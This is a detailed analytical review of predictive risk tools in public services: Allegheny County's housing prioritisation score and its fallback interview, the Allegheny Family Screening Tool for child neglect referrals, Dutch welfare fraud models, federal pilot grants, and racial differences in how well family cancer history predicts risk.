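The AHA replaced most of the questions with records. The Centre for Social Data Analytics trained the first version on 5,531 assessments from January 2016 to March 2017. That version used more than 370 predictors for each person, such as days in a shelter and months in jail, and another 736 for the other adults and children in a family. Most of these are counts or yes/no indicators of contact with a service, so someone who has had no contact with county services gets a zero for almost every predictor.

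These records omit privately paid care, but more than 90% of people in the homelessness system were on Medicaid or uninsured, so the gap is smaller than it would be among county residents in general.

The first version predicted psychiatric admissions, frequent emergency room visits and jail bookings, but not homelessness. The centre tried three measures of future homelessness and rejected them all. The county can observe homelessness only when someone uses a shelter or another housing service, or meets an outreach worker. About 85% of the people who got no long-term housing did not reappear within a year. The county can't tell from its records how many of them had found a home, left the county or slept somewhere out of sight.

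The people the homelessness models rated highest were also no more likely than others to die within the year, while those rated highest by the other three models were about twice as likely. The centre concluded that people with long shelter records were probably not those in most danger. However, the measure partly produces this result, because people must survive most of the year to have repeated shelter stays. The comparison is also imprecise because only about 1.5% of people in the data died.

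The centre dropped a model of addiction treatment for a related reason. A person in treatment has a drug problem but is also getting help, so a treatment record can be both a bad sign and a good one. The centre acknowledges that emergency room visits have some of the same weakness, because people without transport may be sicker but visit less.

### A flag based on the age of an ID

Each person in the county's Data Warehouse has a client ID. When someone asks for housing, the software attaches a data-quality flag to the score. The flag is 1 if the ID has existed for at least 90 days and 0 if it is newer. A household with several adults gets the average of their flags. If the result is below 1, staff are supposed to use a fallback assessment, the Alt-AHA.

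The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the flag indicates whether a client has enough history for a usable score. But the age of an ID shows only when the county first registered someone. A man who spent one night in a Pittsburgh shelter in 2017 and then lived in Ohio for years gets a 1, as does a lifelong resident whose employer's insurance paid for every hospital stay.

The flag can catch some linkage errors by accident. If staff fail to match a returning client to an old ID, the system creates a new one with a flag of 0, which prompts a second assessment. A false match doesn't prompt one, because a newcomer who receives a stranger's old ID also receives a flag of 1.

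Other rules cover some of the cases that the flag misses. According to Cheng and colleagues, workers must also use the fallback for people who moved to the county within the last 90 days, who have not lived there consistently, or who are fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. Workers can use it in other cases if they record why. They would use it for the man from Ohio if he mentioned where he had been living, but for the resident with private insurance only if they noticed how few records the county had on him.

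### The fallback assessment

The Alt-AHA is a shorter interview. The Centre for Social Data Analytics took the survey's questions, removed 39 that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, and kept the remaining ones that best predicted the AHA's three outcomes. In the current version, the interviewer asks, for example, how often in the past six months the applicant went to an emergency room, dealt with the police or spent a night in jail.

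It handles one kind of missing information better than the main score does. Applicants can refuse to answer, and for some questions the models give a refusal its own weight instead of counting it as "no". The main score has no equivalent for a hospital stay whose record never reached the county.

In the centre's tests, the fallback was modestly less accurate than the main score, with AUCs of 0.78 against 0.83 for psychiatric admission, 0.74 against 0.79 for emergency visits and 0.70 against 0.71 for jail. But the test group was the wrong one for judging a fallback. It consisted of 5,059 heads of household from the data used to build the AHA, most of whom presumably had ordinary county records, while the county uses the fallback mainly for people who don't. The centre gives no separate figures for newcomers, which would be hard to produce because someone who soon leaves the county can't have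 a jail booking recorded there.

Other communities may come to depend on this kind of interview. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' promotional brochure, *Housing Assistance Screening Tool*, offers them a similar combination of shelter records and about 15 survey questions.

### The higher score counts

The software calculates a main score even for people with a flag of 0. If they also take the fallback assessment, the county uses the higher score. This is reasonable because an empty history lowers the main score, and the interview can correct that. But the rule also means that the fallback can raise someone's priority and never lower it.

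Taking the higher of two scores helps people even if the second score contains no information. Suppose two scores are unrelated and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A single score averages 5.5 and is 8 or more in 30% of cases. The higher of the two averages 7.15 and is 8 or more in 51% of cases.

The two scores in Allegheny are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02 among people who took both assessments, as Cheng and colleagues found. The chance gain is probably smaller than in the example, because people with thin files often have main scores so low that the fallback score is nearly always higher.

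A correlation near zero is still surprising for two scores meant to predict the same events. One explanation is that, for people with few records, the main score mostly reflects how much contact they have had with the county. Selection could also explain it. If workers often ask for a second assessment when the main score looks too low for the client, the people with two scores will be those for whom the scores disagree. Comparing both scores with later events would help separate these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues did not do this.

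The rule works well only if a 10 on the fallback represents the same risk as a 10 on the main score. Cheng and colleagues report that the developers calibrated the two scores to match, but the centre's 2020 test results suggest that they match only loosely. Of the people with a main score of 10, 63% had a psychiatric admission within a year and 42% had a jail booking. For people with a fallback score of 10, the figures were 47% and 33%. People who scored 10 on the interview-based fallback were therefore probably at lower risk, on average, than people who scored 10 from their records, but they got the same priority.

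Staff discretion matters more under such a rule. Karusala and colleagues interviewed workers in another homelessness system, and some admitted to reassessing clients when the score did not match their own view of the client's vulnerability. In Allegheny, a worker who does this can only help the client. Clients with an old ID and a history full of gaps miss out, because nothing prompts a second assessment for them.

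### Who got housing after the launch

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about a third of which took place after the launch. They left out families and young people, whose placement follows additional rules, and the 3% of applicants who were neither Black nor white. They also calculated AHA scores for people assessed before the launch to compare the two periods.

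| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 2,176 | 2,147 | 1,141 | 1,078 |
| Average AHA score | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Average data-quality flag | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Took the fallback | – | – | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled in a housing programme | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Enrolment means that a housing provider accepted the client, who may not have moved in yet.

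White applicants had thinner records and were twice as likely to take the fallback. Workers most often used it with white clients because the clients had not lived consistently in the county, had a low flag or had used few services. The last reason goes beyond what the flag measures, so some workers were evidently judging for themselves whether a file contained too little.

Among people ranked on the main score, Cheng and colleagues found no significant racial gap, and their figures imply enrolment rates of about 20% for Black applicants and 21.5% for white applicants. In the fallback group, the rates were 15.4% for Black applicants and 30.0% for white applicants. White applicants in the fallback group therefore enrolled more often than white applicants with fuller records, even though a long file tends to raise priority for housing. Black applicants in the fallback group enrolled somewhat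 less often than other Black applicants.

Much of the overall gap comes from this group. If its white members had enrolled at the same rate as other white applicants, the gap after the launch would have been about 2 percentage points instead of nearly 4.

The numbers behind these rates are small. The study covers 399 fallback assessments, but 15.4% and 30.0% seem to refer only to people whose fallback score was the one used. They match 14 of 91 Black applicants and 67 of 223 white applicants. The paper's text gives this group as 370 people, which doesn't fit the percentages in its table. A few more Black enrolments would have noticeably narrowed the gap.

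There are also explanations other than the assessment itself. White applicants scored higher on the fallback, averaging 6.1 compared with 5.1. Across the whole sample, they were more likely to be chronically homeless or to report a disability, which can qualify people for more programmes, while Black applicants were more likely to be veterans. Eligibility matters here, since none of the 28 people without a disability in the fallback group got a place.

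Cheng and colleagues tried to adjust for these differences. Before adjustment, the odds of enrolment for Black applicants in the fallback group were about 45% of those for white applicants. After adjustment for score, flag, age, sex, eligibility and date, the estimate was 52%, with a plausible range of about 25% to 109%. The race coefficient was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate had become less precise. The adjusted result therefore supports a gap only weakly, but still more than it supports no gap.

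The same analysis found that, at equal scores, people in the fallback group with an older ID had more than twice the odds of enrolment. Newcomers may be harder to find when a place opens. The county removes people from the waiting list if staff can't reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme.

### A forecast that did not come true

Before the launch, the Centre for Social Data Analytics simulated who would get 415 places for single adults and young people under each tool. Black applicants received 127 places (31%) with the survey and 203 (49%) with the AHA. However, 14 fewer Black families received a place with the AHA.

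After the launch, the Black share of enrolments among single adults was close to the forecast, at about 47% in the data of Cheng and colleagues. But it had already been about 46% under the survey, though the comparison is rough because the groups and periods differ a little. Most of the predicted gain seems to come from a simulated baseline in which the Black share was much lower than it had been in practice. The simulation assigned places strictly by survey score and fixed priority rules, while actual placement also depends on who answers the phone, who qualifies and who accepts.

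The tool changed decisions. Before the launch, the AHA score had no clear relation to enrolment once other factors were taken into account, but afterwards the relation was strong. White applicants with an AHA score of 9 or 10 had been more likely to get a place than Black applicants with the same score. This gap appeared to close afterwards, but the formal test was too imprecise to confirm the change.

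The pandemic makes all before-and-after comparisons harder. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order began in March 2020, five months before the launch, and the county changed its programmes to reduce the number of people without housing. Enrolment rose for both groups while the order was in force, so the tool can't have caused the whole increase.

The researchers also had a stake in the result, which the study discloses. One led the development of the AHA, another advised on its methods, and a third had worked part-time for the county. The county reviewed the paper before publication but could not block it. A developer would be unlikely to invent the study's main finding, which is that racial disparities largely persisted.

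Even a modest gap between groups can matter when housing is scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) gives an example in which only 5% of a city's shelter residents get housing. One group's chance is 5.5% and another's is 4.4%. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes members of the first group about a quarter more likely to get housing.

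### Five per cent or eighteen

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates in its January 2026 FAQ that about 5% of cases lack enough data for a score. The centre's 2020 paper put the expected share below 10%. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 18% of applicants after the launch (399 of 2,219) took the fallback.

These figures partly measure different things. The estimates concern people without enough data, while the 18% also includes people who took the fallback because they had moved around, were fleeing violence or had a worker who doubted the score.

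But the flag alone gives a higher figure than 5%. It is nearly always 0 or 1 for single adults, so averages of 0.91 and 0.82 mean that about 9% of Black and 18% of white applicants had a new ID, or 13% of the two groups combined. The same calculation for the years before the launch gives 8% to 9%, in line with the centre's forecast, so the share of people with new IDs seems to have risen. The centre had expected the pandemic to bring in people who had always just managed to pay their rent, many of whom would have had little previous contact with the county.

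The study's focus on single adults can't explain the whole difference either. Families and young people made up about 36% of assessments. Even if none of them had a new ID, the figure for all applicants would be between 8% and 9%. Perhaps fewer applicants have had new IDs since 2022, or the county counts only the most extreme cases. The department doesn't give the period or method for its estimate.

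A fallback used 5% of the time may get little scrutiny because it looks like a procedure for exceptions, but in the study it was used for a quarter of white single adults.

### Why homeless people's records are thin or wrong

Interviews and observation can show how these gaps arise. For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 workers in Toronto's homelessness system and watched 21 at work for about 60 hours. Toronto does not rank people with a risk score like Allegheny's, but its workers collect similar information.

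Privacy rules there prevent one shelter from seeing what a client told another, so workers ask the same questions repeatedly. People who call the central hotline often find no bed available and have to answer some of the questions again when they call the next day. Tired and angry people then give short or inconsistent answers. One worker described a white man who, when asked about his race, said that he was Black. Workers are instructed to record what people tell them, so the same person can appear under several races in the city's database.

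Workers sometimes record answers they have reason to doubt. In one case, a client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling with the stairs, and reported no medical problems. The workers entered "no medical issues" so that the client could lie down, and left the matter for a housing worker to raise later. A model trained on that form would have treated the client as healthy.

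The setting also affected what was recorded. Only two of the six shelters the researchers visited held these interviews in private. Others held them in a dining hall or near the entrance, where noise drowned out some answers and few people would want to discuss an addiction. Two shelters used paper forms, some of them outdated, and workers skipped details when typing them up between requests for laundry and medication. One worker's shift ended halfway through an interview, and some of the answers were lost.

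Toronto's workers try to correct a client's record over time, adding to it as the client comes to trust them. A person who stays for months may end up with a much better file than someone who arrived last week, so files are least reliable at the start, when an agency that ranks people would calculate a score.

These problems affect both of Allegheny's assessments. The main score draws on shelter records, and the fallback depends on what a person in a crisis is willing to tell a stranger. If people in one group trust the worker less, they may disclose less and get a lower fallback score. That could be one reason Black applicants score lower, but no study has tested it in Allegheny.

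Before the launch, Allegheny County held five discussions with 29 shelter residents, described in *Report on Client Focus Groups* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020). The participants generally preferred the new process to the long survey, but wanted to be able to check the data about them. A woman who had recently moved from another state said the county would have little or nothing on her. Another participant said that people go to hospital for different reasons, sometimes just for shelter, and that a record of the visit might not show the reason.

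The county answered that clients could view their records through an online portal and report mistakes, and that newcomers would get the alternative assessment. A portal helps people find false entries, but it is less useful for missing ones, which the client would have to notice and then prove. The county's staff ran the discussions, and people who need housing may hesitate to criticise the agency that allocates it.

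### The 2025 update

In August 2025, the county replaced the AHA's models. The new models add homelessness as a fourth outcome and give it half the weight, reversing the developers' 2020 decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that the old score barely predicted who would become homeless again. Its AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.68 for the new score.

As a result, men now make up 77% of the single adults with a score of 10, up from 68%, while the racial mix has barely changed. The county attributes this to men's higher risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women used a shelter or had contact with street outreach within a year. If women more often stay with friends or a violent partner instead, part of that difference could come from how the county measures homelessness.

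Housing someone may prevent the events that the models predict. The county therefore trained the new models only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who had. This works only if the county's data capture the reasons for past placements.

The models for psychiatric admissions and emergency visits learned only from people on Medicaid, which changes who is in their training data.

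| Recorded race | All assessments | On Medicaid | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9,540 | 7,815 | 18% |
| White | 7,285 | 5,722 | 21% |
| Other | 613 | 99 | 84% |
| Missing | 570 | 37 | 94% |

The department describes the two sets of people as very similar. This is true of Black and white applicants, but the restriction removes nearly everyone whose race is unrecorded or falls under "other". People without a recorded race have probably had less contact with the county, so the two health models are trained mostly on people with more county records. How well the models work for everyone else is unknown.

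Since 2025, the county has also used software to compare incoming data and new scores with past patterns. After an unusually large change, the software holds back scores until a person has checked them. The software should detect a sudden loss of Medicaid claims data, but it is less suited to gaps that have always existed, because those are part of the past pattern. It could also miss an error that affects few people. If an error cut the scores of one applicant in twenty from 6 to 2, the average would fall by only 0.2.

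The fallback does not seem to have changed when the main score did. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still describes it as three models for the three original outcomes, and the accuracy figures for those outcomes are identical to those from 2020. Its AUC for homelessness is 0.55, barely better than guessing. Neither of the county's January 2026 reports mentions retraining it.

If so, the county now takes the higher of two scores that measure different things. Half of the main score concerns future homelessness, which the fallback can hardly predict. A newcomer who is likely to spend the next year in shelters but has no recent hospital visits or time in jail could score low on both. Another newcomer with several recent emergency visits could get a 10 on the fallback and rank equally with people whose main score of 10 reflects a high risk of homelessness.

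The fallback's older accuracy figures don't show how the two scores compare now. The main score's AUC for psychiatric admissions was 0.83 in the original test, but the version in use before the update reached only 0.66 on the newer data. The fallback's AUC of 0.78 comes from the older data and might also be lower on the newer data.

The two reports also conflict on race. The list of frequently asked questions states that the model uses age and gender but not race, as was the case in 2020. The methodology report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services includes race and ethnicity among 30 demographic predictors that the county considered. The homelessness model kept 29 of them, and the other three models kept between 25 and 27. If the methodology report is right, at least one model almost certainly uses race or ethnicity. The list of questions may repeat an old answer, or the methodology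 report's table may describe the available data instead of what the county gave the models. Applicants can't tell from the two documents whether the county uses race in the models.

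## Deployed child welfare and welfare fraud tools

Having few records can disadvantage an applicant in Allegheny County's housing queue, but a long history of using public services can make a family reported for child neglect in the same county more likely to be investigated. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county has used since August 2016, was the first automated risk model to support decisions in a child protection agency. Critics, independent researchers and its own developers have all studied it.

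### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate ("screen in") or close the report. These other reports made up 85% of those examined in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), and screeners sent 44% of them for investigation.

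The screener lists the people in the household, checks their names against the county's Data Warehouse and runs the tool. For each child, the model estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Its predictors, which do not include race, come from earlier reports, jail and juvenile probation records, birth records and, depending on the version, behavioural health and public benefits records. They cover everyone named in the report, including parents and alleged perpetrators.

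Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But the score predicts removal from the home, which is a decision by officials and a judge. Removal and serious harm are different outcomes, and either can happen without the other.

Scores run from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data. Fewer than half of the children with the highest score, 20, later enter foster care. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If the household meets the rule for a default investigation (a score of at least 18 and a child under 16), the screen shows a "high-risk" label instead of a number. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the label is "low-risk" and the default is to close the report.

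Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do so, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

### Families who pay privately

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known objection to the tool in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). The county's database leaves out private therapists, nannies and drug treatment, so the model may overstate the danger to children in poor families, who depend on public programmes for similar help. It may also understate the danger to children in better-off families, whose sparse records could lead to a low score and a recommendation to close the report.

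Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes AFST scores. The effect may be limited, because the ACLU figures on public benefits suggest that most referred families, Black or not, have some public history. These families may also have had private care that the county cannot see.

Private services may matter more at an earlier stage, by affecting who gets reported. Staff at a public clinic or shelter must report suspected neglect. A family that rarely meets such staff may never get a score, and changing the model would not affect this.

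### The audit's method and figures

The ACLU and its partners obtained anonymised referral records from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables for each family. They also had the weights of several versions of the model and three months of scores from early 2021. They calculated how often each predictor applied to Black and other households, then retrained the model without certain groups of predictors to see what changed.

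| | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| High-risk label | 33% | 20% |
| High-risk label, referrals with five or more people | 47% | 30% |

Part of the gap in high-risk labels between Black and other families comes from showing only the highest score in each household. The auditors found that children's individual scores were distributed similarly in the two groups, except at 1 and 20. Using the highest score raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households.

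This step matters because a household with more children is more likely to include one with a high score. About 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more. If children's scores were independent, 39% of households with three children would have at least one child at that level. Siblings' scores are not independent, so the real increase is smaller. Household size does not explain the racial gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

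Developers usually reported accuracy for individual children, although the county acts on a household score. The auditors found that measuring accuracy by household sometimes gave a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences.

Removing the juvenile probation predictors lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. The auditors got the same result when they removed the predictors that record whether something ever happened. They argue that keeping these predictors is a policy choice, since the model is about as accurate without them.

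But removing these flags also did fairly little to reduce the racial gap. Among referrals with five or more people, the gap in high-risk labels fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, probably because the retrained model gave more weight to other predictors that correlate with the removed flags, as Akpinar and colleagues' theory would suggest. An agency that wants a much smaller gap would have to change more than these flags.

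The audit covers a version of the model that the county had replaced by the time the ACLU published the results in 2023. The county did not respond to the auditors' requests for comment before publication. The auditors believed that the newer model kept several of the design choices they criticised, but they did not have the data to test it.

### Flags that never expire

An "ever" predictor treats a night in jail last month the same as one 20 years ago. It also turns small differences in yearly rates into large differences in records. Suppose 2% of adults in one group and 4% in another go to jail each year, independently of earlier years. After 20 years, an "ever" flag applies to 33% of the first group and 56% of the second, a gap of 23 points. A flag that covered only the past two years would apply to 4% and 8%.

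Many people with old flags have had no trouble since, but a model cannot distinguish them from people with recent trouble unless it has dates. Some AFST predictors use dates. One version included the number of days since a parent last used behavioural health services, so the developers could have treated other entries similarly.

Behavioural health flags are also a problem because they can identify people with disabilities. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023), which worked on the audit, reports that the US Department of Justice shared the ACLU's concern about "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Like addiction treatment in the housing tool, such a flag can be a good sign, because it may show that a parent is getting help.

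Some campaigners want agencies to keep more old records. Safe and Stable Futures argues in a factsheet that expunging old reports destroys information needed to protect children, because a pattern may become visible only when another report arrives. FREOPP, a think tank, argues that agencies should make better use of the data they hold. Since 2018, Pennsylvania has let counties keep some records that the state has expunged from its own database.

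The campaigners have a point, since four reports in a year may reveal a danger that no single report would. But this justifies recording the dates and number of reports rather than a permanent yes/no flag. The small change in AUC also suggests that such flags add little to the AFST's accuracy.

### Before and after adoption

The county and the developers reply that critics should compare the tool with the screeners' earlier decisions, which also had faults. Before August 2016, screeners could read the same county records but had no score and little guidance on how to use the records. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels come from the tool's own scores, calculated afterwards, so the comparison assumes the score is a reasonable measure of risk.

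Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They compared the gap before and after the launch between referrals with at least one Black child and those with White but no Black children.

| Gap between Black and White referrals, in percentage points | Before | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Screened in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | 3.1 |
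| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| A child removed within three months | 3.7 | 1.9 |

These estimates are causal only if the gap would otherwise have stayed about the same. For removals, the researchers could partly check this by comparing neglect referrals with abuse referrals, which the county investigates regardless of the score. The comparison gave a similar but only weakly significant reduction of 1.7 points.

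The software selects an investigation by default for every family with a high score. This seems to explain much of the reduction in the screening gap, because it leaves screeners less discretion to treat similar families differently. The reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals, but across all referrals the gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned.

The researchers also counted apparent mistakes, treating a closed report as a missed case if a child in the report entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of White referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% of Black referrals. The paper reports these as falls of 22% and 11%, but both groups had about three fewer missed cases per 1,000 referrals. Investigations that did not lead to foster care fell slightly in both groups overall, but increased among families with the highest scores.

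Two of the three researchers built the AFST and have an interest in a consulting firm that does similar work, which the paper discloses. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited larger effects from a 2023 draft of the study, including an 83% cut in the screening gap for the highest-risk referrals. The published figure for scores of 18 to 20 is 65%.

Two other studies had broadly similar results. In an earlier independent evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found signs that decisions became more accurate, particularly for White children, but they followed cases for only 17 months and could not reliably detect small effects. In Larimer County, Colorado, Grimon and Mills randomized whether screening staff could see a similar score. When staff could see it, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and the racial gap in contact with the agency narrowed. But only 4% of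 the children involved with the agency were Black, so the racial result is weaker evidence about a county like Allegheny.

These studies are reasonably good evidence that the AFST reduced racial gaps compared with unaided screeners, but they do not answer Eubanks's objection. Screeners used the same database before and after the launch, so a bias from missing private records could affect both periods and not show up in the comparison. The studies also compared families by race, not by whether they relied on public services.

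A tool can reduce differences by race while increasing scrutiny of poor families. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. After agencies adopted risk models, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children and more often for poor and high-risk children. The models did not reduce repeated maltreatment findings. The effects varied between counties. The results may not apply to hotline screening because the study covered tools that agencies use during investigations.

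### When the tool received false zeros

A technical fault in the AFST's first years let researchers see how screeners react to wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown. The study used 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes the tool's launch.

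The main problem was that live database queries wrongly returned zero for some counts and yes/no predictors, so a family with earlier reports could appear to have none. Some inputs also differed for ordinary reasons, such as the county later identifying a different person as the alleged perpetrator. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

Screeners often sent investigators to families whose displayed scores were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited, investigators later opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15% in the second. The screeners had apparently noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

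Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. At the time, a removal score of 18 or more gave a report a "mandatory" label, and closing it required a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little visible difference to screening.

Screeners took the tool into account at least some of the time. The screen-in rate for cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children.

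The screeners had the advantage of knowing what the caller had said, being able to look up the correct records and having learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool's launch would do as well. Interviews by Kawakami and colleagues suggest other obstacles. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the score and did not know which data it used. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved.

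The results also apply only to errors that staff can detect. A screener who sees three earlier reports in the database can ignore a score calculated as if there were none. But if a parent's private treatment was never entered in the database, the screener has no better record to check and may learn of it only if the caller mentions it.

### Foster placement as the outcome measure

The AFST's accuracy depends on whether removal is a good stand-in for danger to a child. Officials may miss serious harm, and they may remove children from one group more readily than from another. Baron and colleagues estimated that, in Michigan, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

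Suppose two groups each have 1,000 reported children who face the same danger, and officials remove 40 children in one group and 62 in the other from their homes. A model trained on removals may predict average risks of 4% and 6.2%, and both figures would pass a calibration check against removals. Leaving race out of the model may not prevent this gap if predictors such as juvenile probation are more common in the second group.

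In the Auckland University of Technology dissertation *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, Dinh (2021) investigated whether using foster placement as an outcome measure can lead to racial disparity in predictions of maltreatment. Vaithianathan, who led the AFST's development, was one of Dinh's supervisors, so the concern is not limited to the tool's opponents.

Injuries that bring a child to hospital are a useful check on risk scores because child protection staff don't decide whether they occur. Eiermann cites early tests in which risk models also predicted injury-related medical visits among high-risk children. This suggests that the scores carry some information about danger, not only about officials' habits. These tests don't show that a given score indicates the same level of danger for every racial group.

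### Error rates for Māori children

*Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models* (Barmomanesh, 2025) used linked records from Statistics New Zealand, covering areas such as benefits, mental health services and criminal sentences, to predict care and protection concerns. It compared several kinds of model, tested them with different amounts of linked data, and then added constraints meant to bring error rates for Māori children closer to those for other children.

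The work found no simple way to combine accuracy with equal treatment. The result depended on which records the researcher linked, which model they used and how well the model worked for each group. An agency that adds another database should therefore recheck the errors for each group.

Even correct risk scores can produce unequal error rates when one group has more recorded outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives every child a risk of either 50% or 10%, and the agency flags those at 50%. Each group has 1,000 children, with 500 at the higher risk in the first group and 200 in the second. Among children with no recorded outcome, the agency would be expected to flag 250 of 700 (36%) in the first group and 100 of 820 (12%) in the second.

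| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the outcome | 300 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 44% |

To equalise these rates, the agency would have to use different cut-offs for each group or change scores that were already correct. Either change might still be justified if the records exaggerate the difference between the groups. If officials notice or record concerns about Māori families more readily, part of their higher recorded risk would reflect official attention. The error rates alone cannot show how much, because they are calculated from the same records.

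### Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Some European cities, including Rotterdam from 2017 to 2021, have used risk models to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained Rotterdam's model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. The model's 315 predictors included caseworkers' opinions of their clients. Data preparation reduced some written comments to a yes/no entry for whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism were recorded the same way. Women and people with weak Dutch tended to get higher scores than otherwise similar people.

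Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with a smaller model called Smart Check, which Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described in 2025. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reduced the gap by reweighting the training records. When the city tried it on new applications in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project. A correction that works on old records may fail on new applicants, so a live trial needs its own check of errors by group.

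### Tools in use in late 2026

Allegheny County still describes the AFST as part of its screening process. Safe and Stable Futures, which supports such tools, also lists Northampton County in Pennsylvania and Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado. According to its factsheet, Idaho uses a model statewide for hotline reports and investigations, while Los Angeles County uses one to help supervisors oversee investigations.

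StateScoop, a news site about state government technology, listed Oregon as a user of these tools in December 2025, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say Oregon halted its tool over concerns about its effect on Black families. California dropped a plan for a statewide model, partly for similar reasons, although Los Angeles County went ahead with its own. StateScoop also reported that many agencies hesitate because they worry their data are not clean enough.

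The US government now wants more child welfare agencies to adopt predictive models. In March 2026, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (Administration for Children and Families [ACF], 2026) argued that these models are more accurate and consistent than the questionnaires most agencies use, and that they could reduce disparities. ACF then offered $6 million in grants for states to pilot them (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026).

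The Administration for Children and Families set out the detailed rules in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). The agency planned ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects, and hotline screening is one of the uses that interest it most. Recipients must plan how to update the model's weights, check its thresholds and allow staff to override it. The agency also asks them to improve data quality and involve families in design and oversight.

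The monitoring duties listed in the notice do not include comparing errors between racial groups. The notice also bars recipients, to the extent the law permits, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. An agency could reasonably worry that this ban covers a study of errors by race, even though the government presents smaller disparities as a benefit of the models.

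Indiana's child welfare agency plans to use an algorithm to match children with suitable foster homes, not to score families reported for neglect. It is one of ten agencies that received grants, and its project began on 30 September, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The important gaps for such a tool would be in the records of past placements and foster homes.

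## Statistical studies of health, credit and arrest data

A tool like Allegheny's combines dozens or hundreds of predictors, so a study of its overall effect seldom shows how informative any one entry is. Statisticians can compare how well a single entry, such as a relative's cancer or an old default, predicts the outcome in different groups. They can also test the outcome measure by checking whether a dollar of medical spending represents the same amount of illness in each group, or an arrest the same amount of crime.

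### Family history and colorectal cancer

People whose parent or sibling has had colorectal cancer are at higher risk of it, so doctors often screen them earlier. But a "no" under family history can be wrong if the doctor never asked or the patient didn't know. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested whether a recorded family history predicts cancer equally well for Black and White people. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States, most of whom joined the study through community health centres.

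| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Didn't know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for family history | 0.98 | 1.74 |
| Plausible range of the odds ratio | 0.72 to 1.29 | 1.25 to 2.38 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.74 means that White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than other White participants of the same age. For Black participants the ratio was about 1, so knowing whether they reported a family history barely helped predict their risk.

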